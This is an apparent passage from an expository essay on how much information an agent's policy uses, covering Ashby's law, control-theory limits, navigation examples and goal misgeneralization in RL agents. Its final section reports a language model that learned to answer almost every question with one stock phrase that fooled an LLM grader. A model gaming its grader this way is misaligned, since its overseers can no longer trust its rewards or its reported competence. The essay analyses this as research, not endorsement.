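In Feng and Zhong's formula problem, the agent always has two actions, so I(S;A) cannot exceed 1 bit. If half the formulas that come up are satisfiable, the optimal first choice carries exactly 1 bit. If only one in a hundred is satisfiable, it carries 0.08 bits. Neither figure changes if the formulas grow from ten variables to ten thousand, although the search for a satisfying assignment may become infeasible.

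Liberatore's problem is more extreme. With n = 3, the optimal choice between the two declarations carries less than a billionth of a bit of information, because "unsatisfiable" is almost always right. This figure shrinks as n grows, while the exact policy gets harder to compute, so a policy can be intricate even when its choices carry almost no information. An observer would almost certainly see "unsatisfiable" every time and conclude that the policy was constant.

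A one-bit choice can be arbitrarily hard. Liberatore mentions the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. The answer is a single bit, but no algorithm can compute it for every program.

The circuit-filling problem shows the opposite mismatch. An agent that fills in 1,024 gates in numerical order picks each gate equally often, and the state determines which comes next. This policy therefore uses log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits per move, although finding the next gate is easy. An agent that picked at random among the ready gates would often use fewer. Ranking policies by bits would put the numerical-order policy far above the policy for the NP-complete problem.

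Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute such mismatches partly to the assumption, shared by Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity, that observers have unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can decipher them. They therefore propose counting only the information that a chosen, limited set of prediction methods can extract.

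That change would not make the measure track difficulty here. Suppose half the formulas are satisfiable and no fast method can tell which ones better than guessing. The formula would then give an observer limited to fast methods no usable information about the optimal first action, and the measure would fall from 1 bit to 0 because the policy is hard to compute.

The distinction matters for research that treats policy information as mental effort. Wu and Sims predict an agent's reaction time in each state as a baseline plus an amount proportional to D(s), the divergence between its policy in that state and its overall habits. They simulated this on grids of 64 and 48 cells, where a learned table supplies the value of each action and the agent has little left to work out. In the formula problem with half the formulas satisfiable, D(s) for the first choice is 1 bit for every formula, so the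 predicted reaction time is the same for three variables as for three thousand. The prediction accounts for the effort of departing from a habit but omits the time needed to work out whether to do so.

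## Holding a system steady: a constant result that needs varied action

Many objectives amount to keeping a quantity at a fixed value, its set point. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and an autopilot for the heading of a plane. The objective is very short, for example a reward of 1 when the quantity is at the set point and 0 otherwise. If the agent succeeds, the quantity hardly changes, but how much the agent's actions change depends on how the quantity would behave without the agent.

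In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances of heat and cold. The buyer can't tell from the better bath's temperature record what the disturbances were. Similarly, a good pilot's passengers can't tell from the ride whether it is gusty outside. A good regulator stops information about the disturbances from reaching the quantity it protects.

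Ashby described two extreme ways to hold a system steady. A tortoise's shell makes all kinds of blows and bites negligible, so the tortoise need not respond to them. A fencer without armor has to watch the opponent and parry each attack differently. Both may come away unharmed, but only the fencer needs information about the attack.

### Eight disturbances and eight corrections

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7 around a circle, and the set point is 0. A disturbance knocks the dial to one of the eight positions with equal probability. The agent sees the position and turns the dial forward by 0 to 7 places. Each position needs a different turn to bring the dial back to 0. From position 3, for example, the agent must turn it forward 5 places.

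The policy has the same structure as in the symbol task, with positions in place of symbols and turns in place of keys, so the policy information is 3 bits. Here, though, someone who looks at the dial only after each correction will see it at 0 every time.

Ashby's law of requisite variety ("only variety can destroy variety") gives the general limit. It can be shown with a table that has a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the outcome in each cell. If no outcome occurs twice in the same column, as with the dial, an agent that always gives the same response gets as many different outcomes as there are disturbances. It can get the same outcome from two disturbances only by responding to them differently. With r disturbances and c responses, there must therefore be at least r/c different outcomes. An agent that can make only four of the eight turns leaves the dial in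 at least two different positions, and an agent that can make only one leaves it in all eight.

Ashby also derived the law in terms of entropy. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The bracket is the policy information, with the disturbance as the state. Making the outcome n bits less uncertain than the disturbance therefore takes at least n bits of policy information. The responses must depend on the disturbance as well as vary. Someone who turns the dial at random has no policy information, like the tennis player who tosses a coin, and the dial can end up anywhere.

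The limit is lower if the system absorbs some of the disturbance itself, and Ashby subtracted a constant K to allow for this. Suppose that after each turn a ratchet drops the dial from any odd position to the even one below it. For any given turn, two disturbances now lead to each outcome, so K is 1 bit. Four different turns are enough to bring the dial to 0 every time, so the policy needs 2 bits instead of 3. If a spring pulled the dial back to 0 from any position, K would be 3 bits and the agent would not need to act.

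People often leave K out of the law and say that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn point out in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web) that this version is false in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complex environment although it can only speed up or slow down its random movements. The tortoise is a clearer case, because a bacterium chooses repeatedly, and twenty choices between two actions can carry up to 20 bits.

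### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that does not require Ashby's assumption about the columns of the table. They gave another proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Let X be the state of the system before the agent acts, A the action, and X′ the state afterward. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A).

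ΔH is the entropy reduction H(X) − H(X′), or how much less uncertain the state is after the action. I(X;A) is the policy information. ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that a blind policy, which ignores the state, can achieve from any starting distribution of states. Touchette and Lloyd showed that a blind agent never gains by randomizing, so checking each fixed action is enough to find ΔH_blind.

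The proof treats an agent that can see as a collection of blind ones. Take all the occasions on which the agent chooses some action a. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, usually narrower than the overall one, and the action affects them exactly as it would if a blind agent always chose a. The entropy reduction on those occasions is therefore at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over actions gives

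H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind.

Not knowing the action can only add to the uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|A). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A).

For the dial without a ratchet or spring, a fixed turn moves every position around the circle by the same amount. This cannot reduce uncertainty about the position, so ΔH_blind is 0. Bringing the dial to 0 every time reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 0, so the policy information must be at least 3 bits, which is exactly what the optimal policy uses. With the ratchet, ΔH_blind is 1 bit and the agent must supply the other 2, in agreement with Ashby's law.

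The theorem sets a minimum, and an agent can use more information than its results require. If the agent turns the dial by 3 from position 3, by 4 from position 4, and so on, its policy information is still 3 bits. But the dial ends up spread over the four even positions, so the entropy falls by only 1 bit.

A subtler example comes from Touchette and Lloyd's analysis of controllers that subtract a measured deviation. Suppose a thermometer's random errors have a third of the variance of the temperature itself, and both follow a normal distribution. A reading then carries 1 bit of information about the temperature. A controller that subtracts the whole measured deviation reduces the temperature's entropy by only 0.79 bits, because it also adds the thermometer's errors to the temperature. Subtracting three quarters of the measured deviation reduces the entropy by the full 1 bit.

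The 2000 paper summarizes the theorem by saying that each bit of information gathered removes at most one bit of entropy beyond what control without information can achieve. This is easy to misread, because the comparison allows the blind agent to start from a different distribution. Suppose the agent has two levers instead of the eight turns. The left lever sends positions 0 to 3 to 0 and leaves positions 4 to 7 alone. The right lever sends positions 4 to 7 to 0 and moves positions 0 to 3 up by four. An agent that sees which half the dial is in can always bring it to 0, so it reduces the entropy by 3 bits using 1 bit of information. A blind agent facing the same eight positions can reduce it by only 1 bit, so seeing the half lets the agent remove 2 extra bits. The theorem still holds because the left lever would reduce the entropy by 2 bits if the dial always started in positions 0 to 3,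 which makes ΔH_blind equal to 2.

The theorem covers a single action by an agent without memory. For longer periods, Touchette and Lloyd propose a version that conditions every term on the controller's past.

It also measures success only by entropy, so an agent that always brings the dial to 5 does as well as one that always brings it to 0. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than low entropy and mention distance from a target distribution as one alternative.

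Replacing entropy with expected reward does not work, at least not directly. A blind agent that may choose its starting state can pick the one where its action gains the most reward, and no agent can gain more than that on average, however much it sees. The resulting inequality would be true, but it would also hold without the information term.

### How much information an unstable system needs

Holding a quantity steady usually takes many corrections, and small errors can grow between them. Suppose that without correction, a deviation from the set point grows by a factor a at each step, and the controller has only an interval that contains the deviation. If it receives one of M possible messages at each step, it can narrow the interval to one of M equal parts and correct for the middle of that part. The remaining interval then grows by the factor a before the next message, so each step multiplies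 its width by a/M. The interval shrinks over time only if M is greater than a, so each message must carry more than log₂ a bits.

In the simplest case of the data-rate theorem, if deviations double at each step, more than 1 bit per step must pass from measurement to action, and if they grow eightfold, more than 3 bits. Exactly 1 bit per step would keep the uncertainty in the doubling system from growing, but only if nothing disturbed the system again.

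In a system with several variables, deviations can grow in some directions and shrink in others. The factors by which they grow or shrink are the eigenvalues λ of the matrix that describes the system, and the threshold is the sum of log₂ |λ| over the eigenvalues with |λ| > 1. With factors of 2, 8 and ½, the threshold is 1 + 3 = 4 bits per step, since the factor of ½ adds nothing.

*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same limit applies when the bottleneck is the sensor instead of the link to the controller. Keeping the average squared deviation bounded takes at least the threshold rate, with or without continuing random disturbances. Without such disturbances, a rate above the threshold is enough to bring the deviation to zero under some further conditions, but certain sensors need an additional margin.

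Li and colleagues measure the rate as directed information, which counts only what each new observation adds to the earlier ones. Policy information, I(S;A), ignores this history, but the theorem still sets a minimum for it. If a policy depends only on the present state, each action can be treated as an observation of that state. Earlier actions can make the next one easier to predict, so it adds at most I(S;A) bits to what they provided. I(S;A) must therefore be at least the threshold rate, which is 1 bit for the doubling system.

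Messages with a fixed number of possible values need slightly more than the threshold. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that, under random disturbances, the smallest sufficient number of values is *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus 1. Deviations that double require three values, those that grow eightfold require nine, and those that grow by any factor below 2 require only two.

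Kostina and colleagues describe a controller whose only input is whether the quantity is above or below its set point. Suppose the deviation grows by half at each step, each new disturbance is at most 1 in size, and the deviation starts at no more than 12. Without correction, it could reach 18 after one step, before the new disturbance is added. The controller pushes the quantity by 9 toward the set point, which leaves a deviation of at most 9, or 10 with the new disturbance. The next push is 7.5, and the limit on the deviation falls to 8.5. Over time the limit approaches 4 and the pushes approach 3. The quantity then stays within about 4 of its set point, but the controller still has to choose between pushing up and pushing down at every step.

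Occasional very large disturbances would defeat this scheme, because they could move the quantity beyond the range of the pushes. Kostina and colleagues solve this without a larger message. Every so often, the single bit indicates whether the deviation is still within its expected limit. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing, and the following bits indicate whether the deviation is within larger and larger limits, until one holds.

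All these results are for linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that in nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilizing it from any starting point are fundamentally different problems. A nonlinear system's rate of expansion is also not necessarily its data-rate threshold, according to *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026).

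Touchette and Lloyd tested their limit on a nonlinear system, the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaotic sequences of numbers. They simulated about 10,000 trajectories and used small adjustments to hold them near one of four unstable points. Near these points, small differences grow by an average factor of between 1.19 and 1.73 per step, or 0.25 to 0.79 bits. The limit implies that the trajectories must occupy an interval at least this many times as wide as the sensor's resolution. In the simulations, the interval was always at least that wide, but only slightly wider. With a sensor that made random errors, control was clearly worse than the theoretical best.

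### The same objective in a system that settles by itself

The same objective can apply to a system in which deviations halve at each step instead of growing. If the agent does nothing, a deviation of 12 becomes 6, then 3, then 1.5, and approaches zero. If new disturbances of at most 1 keep arriving, the deviation eventually stays within about 2. Doing nothing is a constant policy, so its policy information is 0 bits.

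| Deviation after one step without correction | Threshold rate, in bits per step | Message values needed under random disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0 | 1 (no information) |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.58 | 2 |
| Twice as large | 1 | 3 |
| Eight times as large | 3 | 9 |

The figure of 0 bits depends on what counts as success. Doing nothing is enough if the agent only has to keep the quantity bounded, or bring it to the set point eventually when there are no new disturbances. If the reward penalizes the squared deviation at every step but not the corrections, the best policy is to cancel each deviation at once, which requires information about its size. Under random disturbances, doing nothing makes the average squared deviation a third larger than the lowest possible. As with the colony of cells, accepting slightly less reward can greatly reduce the information the policy needs.

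In *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, Polani (2011) treats I(S;A) as the burden of making decisions and studies how an agent's environment and body can reduce it. The halving system is an extreme case, in which the environment stabilizes the system without the agent's help.

### Do steady outcomes mean a simple controller?

The generalization holds for the tortoise and the halving system but fails for the fencer and the doubling system. Nobody could tell these cases apart by their outcomes alone. A dial with a strong spring and a dial with a perfect agent both stand at 0 after every disturbance, but the spring needs no policy and the agent needs 3 bits.

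If an observer knows how the system responds to each action, steadiness can even be evidence of high policy information. Suppose the observer knows that the dial has no spring or ratchet, and that disturbances move it to all eight positions equally often. If the dial always returns to 0, the observer can conclude that the agent is using at least 3 bits, because an agent that used less would leave the dial in varying positions. In such a system, a steadier outcome requires the agent's actions to depend more on the state.

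The generalization is more accurate if "simple" means having a short description. "Turn the dial until it shows 0" is a short rule, and so is "push toward the set point". But steady outcomes don't guarantee a short rule. If someone scrambled the dial's controls, the agent could still return the dial to 0 every time, but it would need a list of which control to use in each position, like the list for the shuffled keys.

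Whether a system looks varied or constant also depends on which quantity an observer watches. In one of Ashby's examples, a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. In another, a driver on a winding lane turns the steering wheel continually, while the car's distance from the edge of the road barely changes. In both cases the varied action keeps the other quantity steady.

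An observer can mistake varied actions for constant ones, because policy information doesn't depend on the size of an action. If the doubling system has no new disturbances and its controller receives 2 bits per step, each message cuts the uncertainty to a quarter and the system then doubles it. The uncertainty and the corrections therefore halve at every step, and after twenty steps both are about a million times smaller. Each correction is still a choice among four options and takes 2 bits, but an instrument that reads to three decimal places might register no action.

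## Reaching a place: one objective whose information cost depends on where the target is

A system whose deviations double needs a very different policy from one whose deviations halve, although the objective is the same. In navigation, the policy information changes when the target moves, even if the space and the dynamics stay the same.

### A corridor of eleven cells

Suppose a corridor has 11 cells, numbered from left to right, and the agent can step left or right. A step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the target. The other ten cells are the states, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them.

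If the target is cell 11, stepping right is best in all ten other cells, so "always go right" is optimal and the policy information is 0 bits. If the target is cell 6, the five cells to its left need a step right and the five to its right need a step left. Each action occurs half the time and the cell determines which, so the policy information is 1 bit. If the target is cell 2, only cell 1 needs a step right and the other nine need a step left, which gives −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits. Every cell has a single best action, so no optimal policy can have lower figures than these.

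| Target cell | Split of the ten starting cells | Policy information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 11 | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 10 | 9 and 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 or 9 | 8 and 2 | 0.72 |
| 4 or 8 | 7 and 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 or 7 | 6 and 4 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 5 and 5 | 1 |

The objective is equally long for each target. "Reach cell 11", "reach cell 6" and "reach cell 2" differ only in the cell number, and four binary digits are enough to write any of the eleven numbers. But the policy information ranges from 0 bits to 1 bit, the maximum with two actions.

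These figures count each starting cell once. An agent that walks from cell 11 to cell 2 moves left nine times, and one trip to cell 2 from each of the ten other cells takes 46 steps in total, only one of which goes right. If we count every visit, the figure for target cell 2 falls to 0.15 bits, while those for cells 6 and 11 stay at 1 and 0.

The penalty for each step also affects how much information the agent needs. Without it, the agent would only have to arrive eventually, so it could choose its direction by tossing a coin at every step, because a random walk in a closed corridor eventually reaches every cell. This policy uses 0 bits wherever the target is, but it takes 22 steps on average to reach cell 6, compared with 3 for the agent that uses 1 bit.

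### When an agent can ignore its position

An agent can ignore its position without loss if and only if one action is optimal in every cell. Otherwise, every action is a mistake in some cell, and a policy that ignores position will sometimes make that mistake.

Adding a wall can make one action optimal everywhere. Suppose the target is cell 6 and we add a wall between cells 6 and 7. An agent that starts in cells 7 to 11 can no longer reach the target, so both actions are equally useless there, and "always go right" becomes optimal. The minimum falls from 1 bit to 0 although the target hasn't moved.

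As before, relabeling the actions changes how much information the agent needs only if a label's meaning varies from state to state. If the left and right buttons are swapped only in the even-numbered cells, an agent heading for cell 11 has to press one button in five cells and the other button in the other five. It then needs 1 bit to walk the same route that took 0 bits before. For a target in cell 6, swapping the buttons only in cells 7 to 11 reduces the requirement from 1 bit to 0, because the same button now brings the agent closer from either side. Two actions called "toward the target" and "away from the target" would reduce the requirement to 0 for every target, much as "take all" did for the heap of counters. The mechanism that carries out "toward the target" would then need the information instead.

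If the target moves between trips, its position becomes part of the state. Suppose the agent and the target are equally likely to be in any pair of different cells. The optimal policy goes right half the time and uses 1 bit of information. The agent's own position provides 0.36 bits, since an agent near the left end usually has to go right. Once that position is known, the target provides the other 0.64 bits, which are the goal information here. An agent that always goes right uses no information and reaches the target in half of all trips.

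The corridor fixes this division because each combination of position and target has only one best action. Where several routes are equally short, the agent has some choice. *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (van Dijk, 2013) found that an agent can, up to a point, exchange information about its state for information about its goal without performing worse. For example, if all the possible targets are in the top row of a grid, an agent can first go straight up without knowing its target, but it needs to know when it has reached the top row. Van Dijk calls behavior that is the same for many goals ritualized.

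### Corners and centers

The difference in information cost between a target at the end of the corridor and one in the middle is larger in two dimensions. Suppose the agent can move up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 grid, and the 24 cells other than the target count equally.

If the target is the bottom right corner, the agent must go right from the other four cells in the bottom row and down from the other four cells in the right-hand column. In the remaining 16 cells, both moves are optimal. An agent that chooses between them at random in those cells moves right half the time overall, so its behavior there matches its average behavior and those cells contribute 0 bits. The eight cells in the target's row or column contribute 1 bit each, so the average is 8/24, or 0.33 bits. If the target is in the center, the agent makes all four moves equally often overall. The eight cells in the target's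 row or column have one optimal move and contribute 2 bits each, and the other 16 have two optimal moves and contribute 1 bit each. The average is 32/24, or 1.33 bits, four times as much.

*A space of goals* sums the divergence D(s) over every step of a route on this grid. Going from a corner to the center takes 5.42 bits and going back takes 1.42, although both routes are four steps long. The paper attributes the difference to the walls, which stop the agent from overshooting a target in the corner. If the target lies halfway between the center and the bottom right corner, the last step takes 1.35 bits from the cell above the target and 3.22 bits from the cell below. Most of the grid is above the target, so the agent usually moves down and rarely up.

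The effect of the walls depends on what happens when the agent bumps into one. On this grid it only loses a step, so an agent penalized for using information can drift along a wall. On a 7 × 7 grid that also allows diagonal moves, with each bit penalized as much as 14 steps, an agent with a target near the center does better to go to a corner first. In one case this reduces the combined penalty for steps and information by about 19%, not counting any penalty for switching policies. If bumping into a wall were heavily penalized, going to a corner would instead add a lot to the total.

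At 100 steps per bit, an agent can get stuck beside its target. Suppose it starts in a corner, with the target in the next cell along the wall. Because information is weighted so heavily, the best single policy makes nearly the same moves everywhere, and from this corner those moves mostly run into walls. Each move has only about a 1.6% chance of reaching the target. Using one policy to reach the diagonal neighbor and another to go from there to the target reduces the combined cost from 73.9 to 10.9.

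### Choosing a route that needs less attention

An agent can also reduce its policy information by choosing where to walk. Van Dijk and Polani simulated an agent crossing a marsh of 40 × 17 cells from west to east. At each step it jumps northeast, east or southeast. The penalty for a jump is normally 1, but it is 10 if the agent lands in water. One path is dry land all the way across, another is land that ends in a strip of water, and two others consist of lily pads.

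Jumps from land go where the agent intends, and several actions there keep it dry. Half the jumps from a lily pad end one cell too far north or south, so only one action is best in each cell on the pads.

The dry path and the lily pads lead to the same optimal score, about −19. One optimal policy used the dry path and the lily pads next to it equally often, which took about 1.04 bits per step, out of a maximum of 1.58 with three actions. A policy that accounted for the information it would need later used the dry path whenever it could and needed 0.78 bits per step, although it had to process more information in the first five columns to get onto that path.

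As with cell 2 in the corridor, weighting the states differently changes the result. For another optimal policy in the marsh, van Dijk and Polani measured 0.86 bits when they counted all cells equally and 1.07 bits when they counted the cells the agent visited.

### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places.

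The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

"Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training equally well because the coin was always at the right end. A policy that was optimal for one was optimal for the other, as in the corridor with the target in cell 11. Measuring policy information during training could not have distinguished the two objectives. A quantity that never varies has zero mutual information with everything, so even an agent that would have followed the coin anywhere used 0 bits about its position.

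A third possibility was that the agent had learned "go to the wall". To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "go right". Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

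Success rates alone are a poor guide to how completely the agents ignored the coin, because an agent starts on the left and often hits the coin by accident on its way right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a blind program that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may arise because the agent, unlike the blind program, could avoid monsters and lava and keep from getting stuck.

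In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison by repeating the experiment with ten agents and testing them with the coin visible and invisible. The agents earned nearly identical rewards in both cases. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that treats it as invisible, so some dependence on the coin may have remained.

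The policy therefore used little information about the coin, given everything else on the screen. But it was far from constant, because the agents needed information about the obstacles to jump at the right moments and avoid monsters. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues' agent stayed at the left because monsters blocked the way to the right, even though it could have reached the coin before they got near. Nobody measured I(S;A) for these agents in bits, but it can be high even when a policy uses little information about one feature of the state.

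Armstrong and colleagues also tried to recover the intended goal without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their algorithm compared images from training with unlabeled images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right end. A person can choose between them by picking one of two pictures, which provides one bit. After further training on the correct candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

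### How much the target has to move

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents behaved much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and that more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level, and their agents then found coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using the location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

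Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common the informative levels have to be. The intended goal and a substitute called for the same behavior in most training levels and for different behavior in the rest, a share they varied from 0.001% to 10%. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong behavior until that share reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a game of keys and chests, where agents tended to collect more keys than they could use, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent could go to the dish instead. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

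Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and the goals call for different behavior in a share α of the levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the substitute then loses at most α on average. If training only finds policies within some margin of the optimum, and α is no larger than that margin, training could produce this policy. The theorem shows only that the failure is possible, because it assumes nothing about which of the nearly optimal policies training is more likely to produce. In the corridor, if the target is in cell 11 on 99 of every 100 trips, an agent that always goes right fails on at most one trip in 100. It loses very little reward and needs no information about the target.

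Their remedy is to make the informative levels more common during training by choosing levels with high regret, which is the difference between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so those levels are chosen more often. With this method, 1% was enough in the maze with cheese in the corner. The most flexible version, which received exact regret values, worked in all three environments even at 0.001%. Exact values are rarely available in practice. With estimated values, the same version did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests, because agents seldom achieved high scores there by chance and the estimates were poor.

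Sometimes we can see directly which parts of the state a policy uses. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent learned to cross a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. After training with random positions, it solved the new grids. Getting stuck is arguably a loss of competence rather than the pursuit of another goal, but it had the same cause, a policy that ignored positions that had never varied.

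Moving the target during training also doesn't always show which of its features the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared at random places in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed color. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colors, and found that shape usually mattered more than color when the agents had to choose between two objects. Preferences from an earlier stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. The features that guide a policy can therefore depend on its training history as well as its latest objective.

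### An agent that learned to count trees

Agents can ignore other parts of the state for the same reason. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which monsters chase the agent, shields destroy monsters, and only apples earn points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the difference.

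In another of their experiments, the agent's own behavior changed how much the state varied. The agent lives on a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops. New trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, and the forest never resets.

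At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. It then learned to chop, even when only one to three trees remained. Most of the forests disappeared, and the agent earned almost no reward for a long time. Next it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forests recovered. By the end it chopped readily when there were seven or more trees and hardly at all when there were six or fewer. In a version where no tree could grow on an empty grid, the agent destroyed the forest and never recovered.

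The later policy depends on more of the state. An agent that chops at every opportunity needs to know where the trees are but not how many are left, while the choice between chopping and waiting can depend on up to 1 bit of information about their number. Early in training, the number of trees hardly varied, so it could not have guided the agent's actions any more than the fixed coin could in CoinRun. It began to vary only because the agent had become good at chopping.

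The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, which is about whether training tends to select simple goals, describes this as simple behavior followed by a more complex goal. It also treats the 256 forests in the experiment as evidence that the result is reproducible, but those were copies of the environment that shared one policy. Shah and colleagues did see the same pattern in separate training runs. The reward was always 1 point per tree, and the change in behavior doesn't require a change of goal. An agent that tried to get as many points as possible from the start, but had never seen a forest run out, would also have begun by chopping every tree it could reach.

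## A language model that gave almost every question the same reply

The CoinRun agents ignored the coin but still had to respond to monsters and other obstacles. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that ended up ignoring almost everything about the questions it was given and still earned high rewards.

The model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 30,000 varied questions. The state is the question, and the action is the whole reply. A model with 72 billion parameters received the question, a reference answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply agreed with the reference. The reward was 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". Developers use language models as graders because fixed matching rules often fail to recognize a correct answer written in a different form.

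During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions from the same collection. For 94.26% of them, it wrote only the same stock introduction to a solution. Most of the other replies were similar introductions with nothing after them. The grader marked about 90% of the replies correct.

### At most half a bit

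Zhao and colleagues list the 13 most common replies with their frequencies, which add up to 99.24%. The remaining 0.76% is 38 replies. Assuming all 38 are different gives an upper limit on the entropy.

| Replies | Share of the 5,000 | Contribution to H(A), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Most common reply | 94.26% | 0.080 |
| Second most common | 3.00% | 0.152 |
| Eleven others on the list | 1.98% | 0.171 |
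| 38 unlisted replies, if all different | 0.76% | 0.093 |
| Total | 100% | 0.496 |

The listed replies contribute 0.40 bits to H(A), which cannot exceed 0.50 bits. Since I(S;A) is at most H(A), the policy information is at most half a bit per question. It may be lower, because the model may have picked some of the rarer replies by chance rather than in response to the question.

Giving 5,000 different answers would take log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits. A model that answered everything correctly would need somewhat less if some questions had the same answer. The collapsed model used at most 4% of the 12.3 bits. There are far more possible replies than questions, so this low figure isn't due to a limit on the number of actions, as it would be for an agent with two buttons.

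The figure also depends on what counts as a single action. All 13 listed replies announce a solution without giving one. Counting them as one action lowers the limit to 0.10 bits, nearly all of which comes from the 38 unlisted replies.

One phrase made up 94% of the replies, although several of these phrases would have satisfied the grader. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a model toward a single outcome, even when several are equally valid. A reply that the model already gives often collects more rewards, which makes it more frequent still. This concentration lowers H(A), but the policy information would also have been low if the model had picked among several phrases at random, like the tennis player who tosses a coin.

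The stock phrase was probably not strictly optimal, since the grader rejected about one reply in ten. But if the grader judges answers accurately, a model that can solve 60% of the questions gets a reward of about 0.6 per question by answering and about 0.9 by writing the phrase. A model that could solve all the questions would get more by answering, but it might need 12 more bits per question to gain the last tenth of the reward. The colony of cells had a similar trade-off.

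### What was the objective?

"The objective" of this training run could mean what the designers intended, what the grader rewarded, or what the model came to pursue.

The designers intended the model to answer questions correctly. This goal can be stated in one sentence, although a program that scored the model would also need the reference answers. The collapsed model answered almost no questions correctly. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward did not match the intended goal, so more training of the same kind would not have helped.

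The grader's verdict is what the training actually rewarded, and it is an elaborate function. At two bytes per parameter, the grader takes up 144 GB, which is more than Böck's table for Connect Four. The full training objective was longer still, because it included a small penalty for drifting away from the original 7-billion-parameter model. (The model drifted a long way anyway.)

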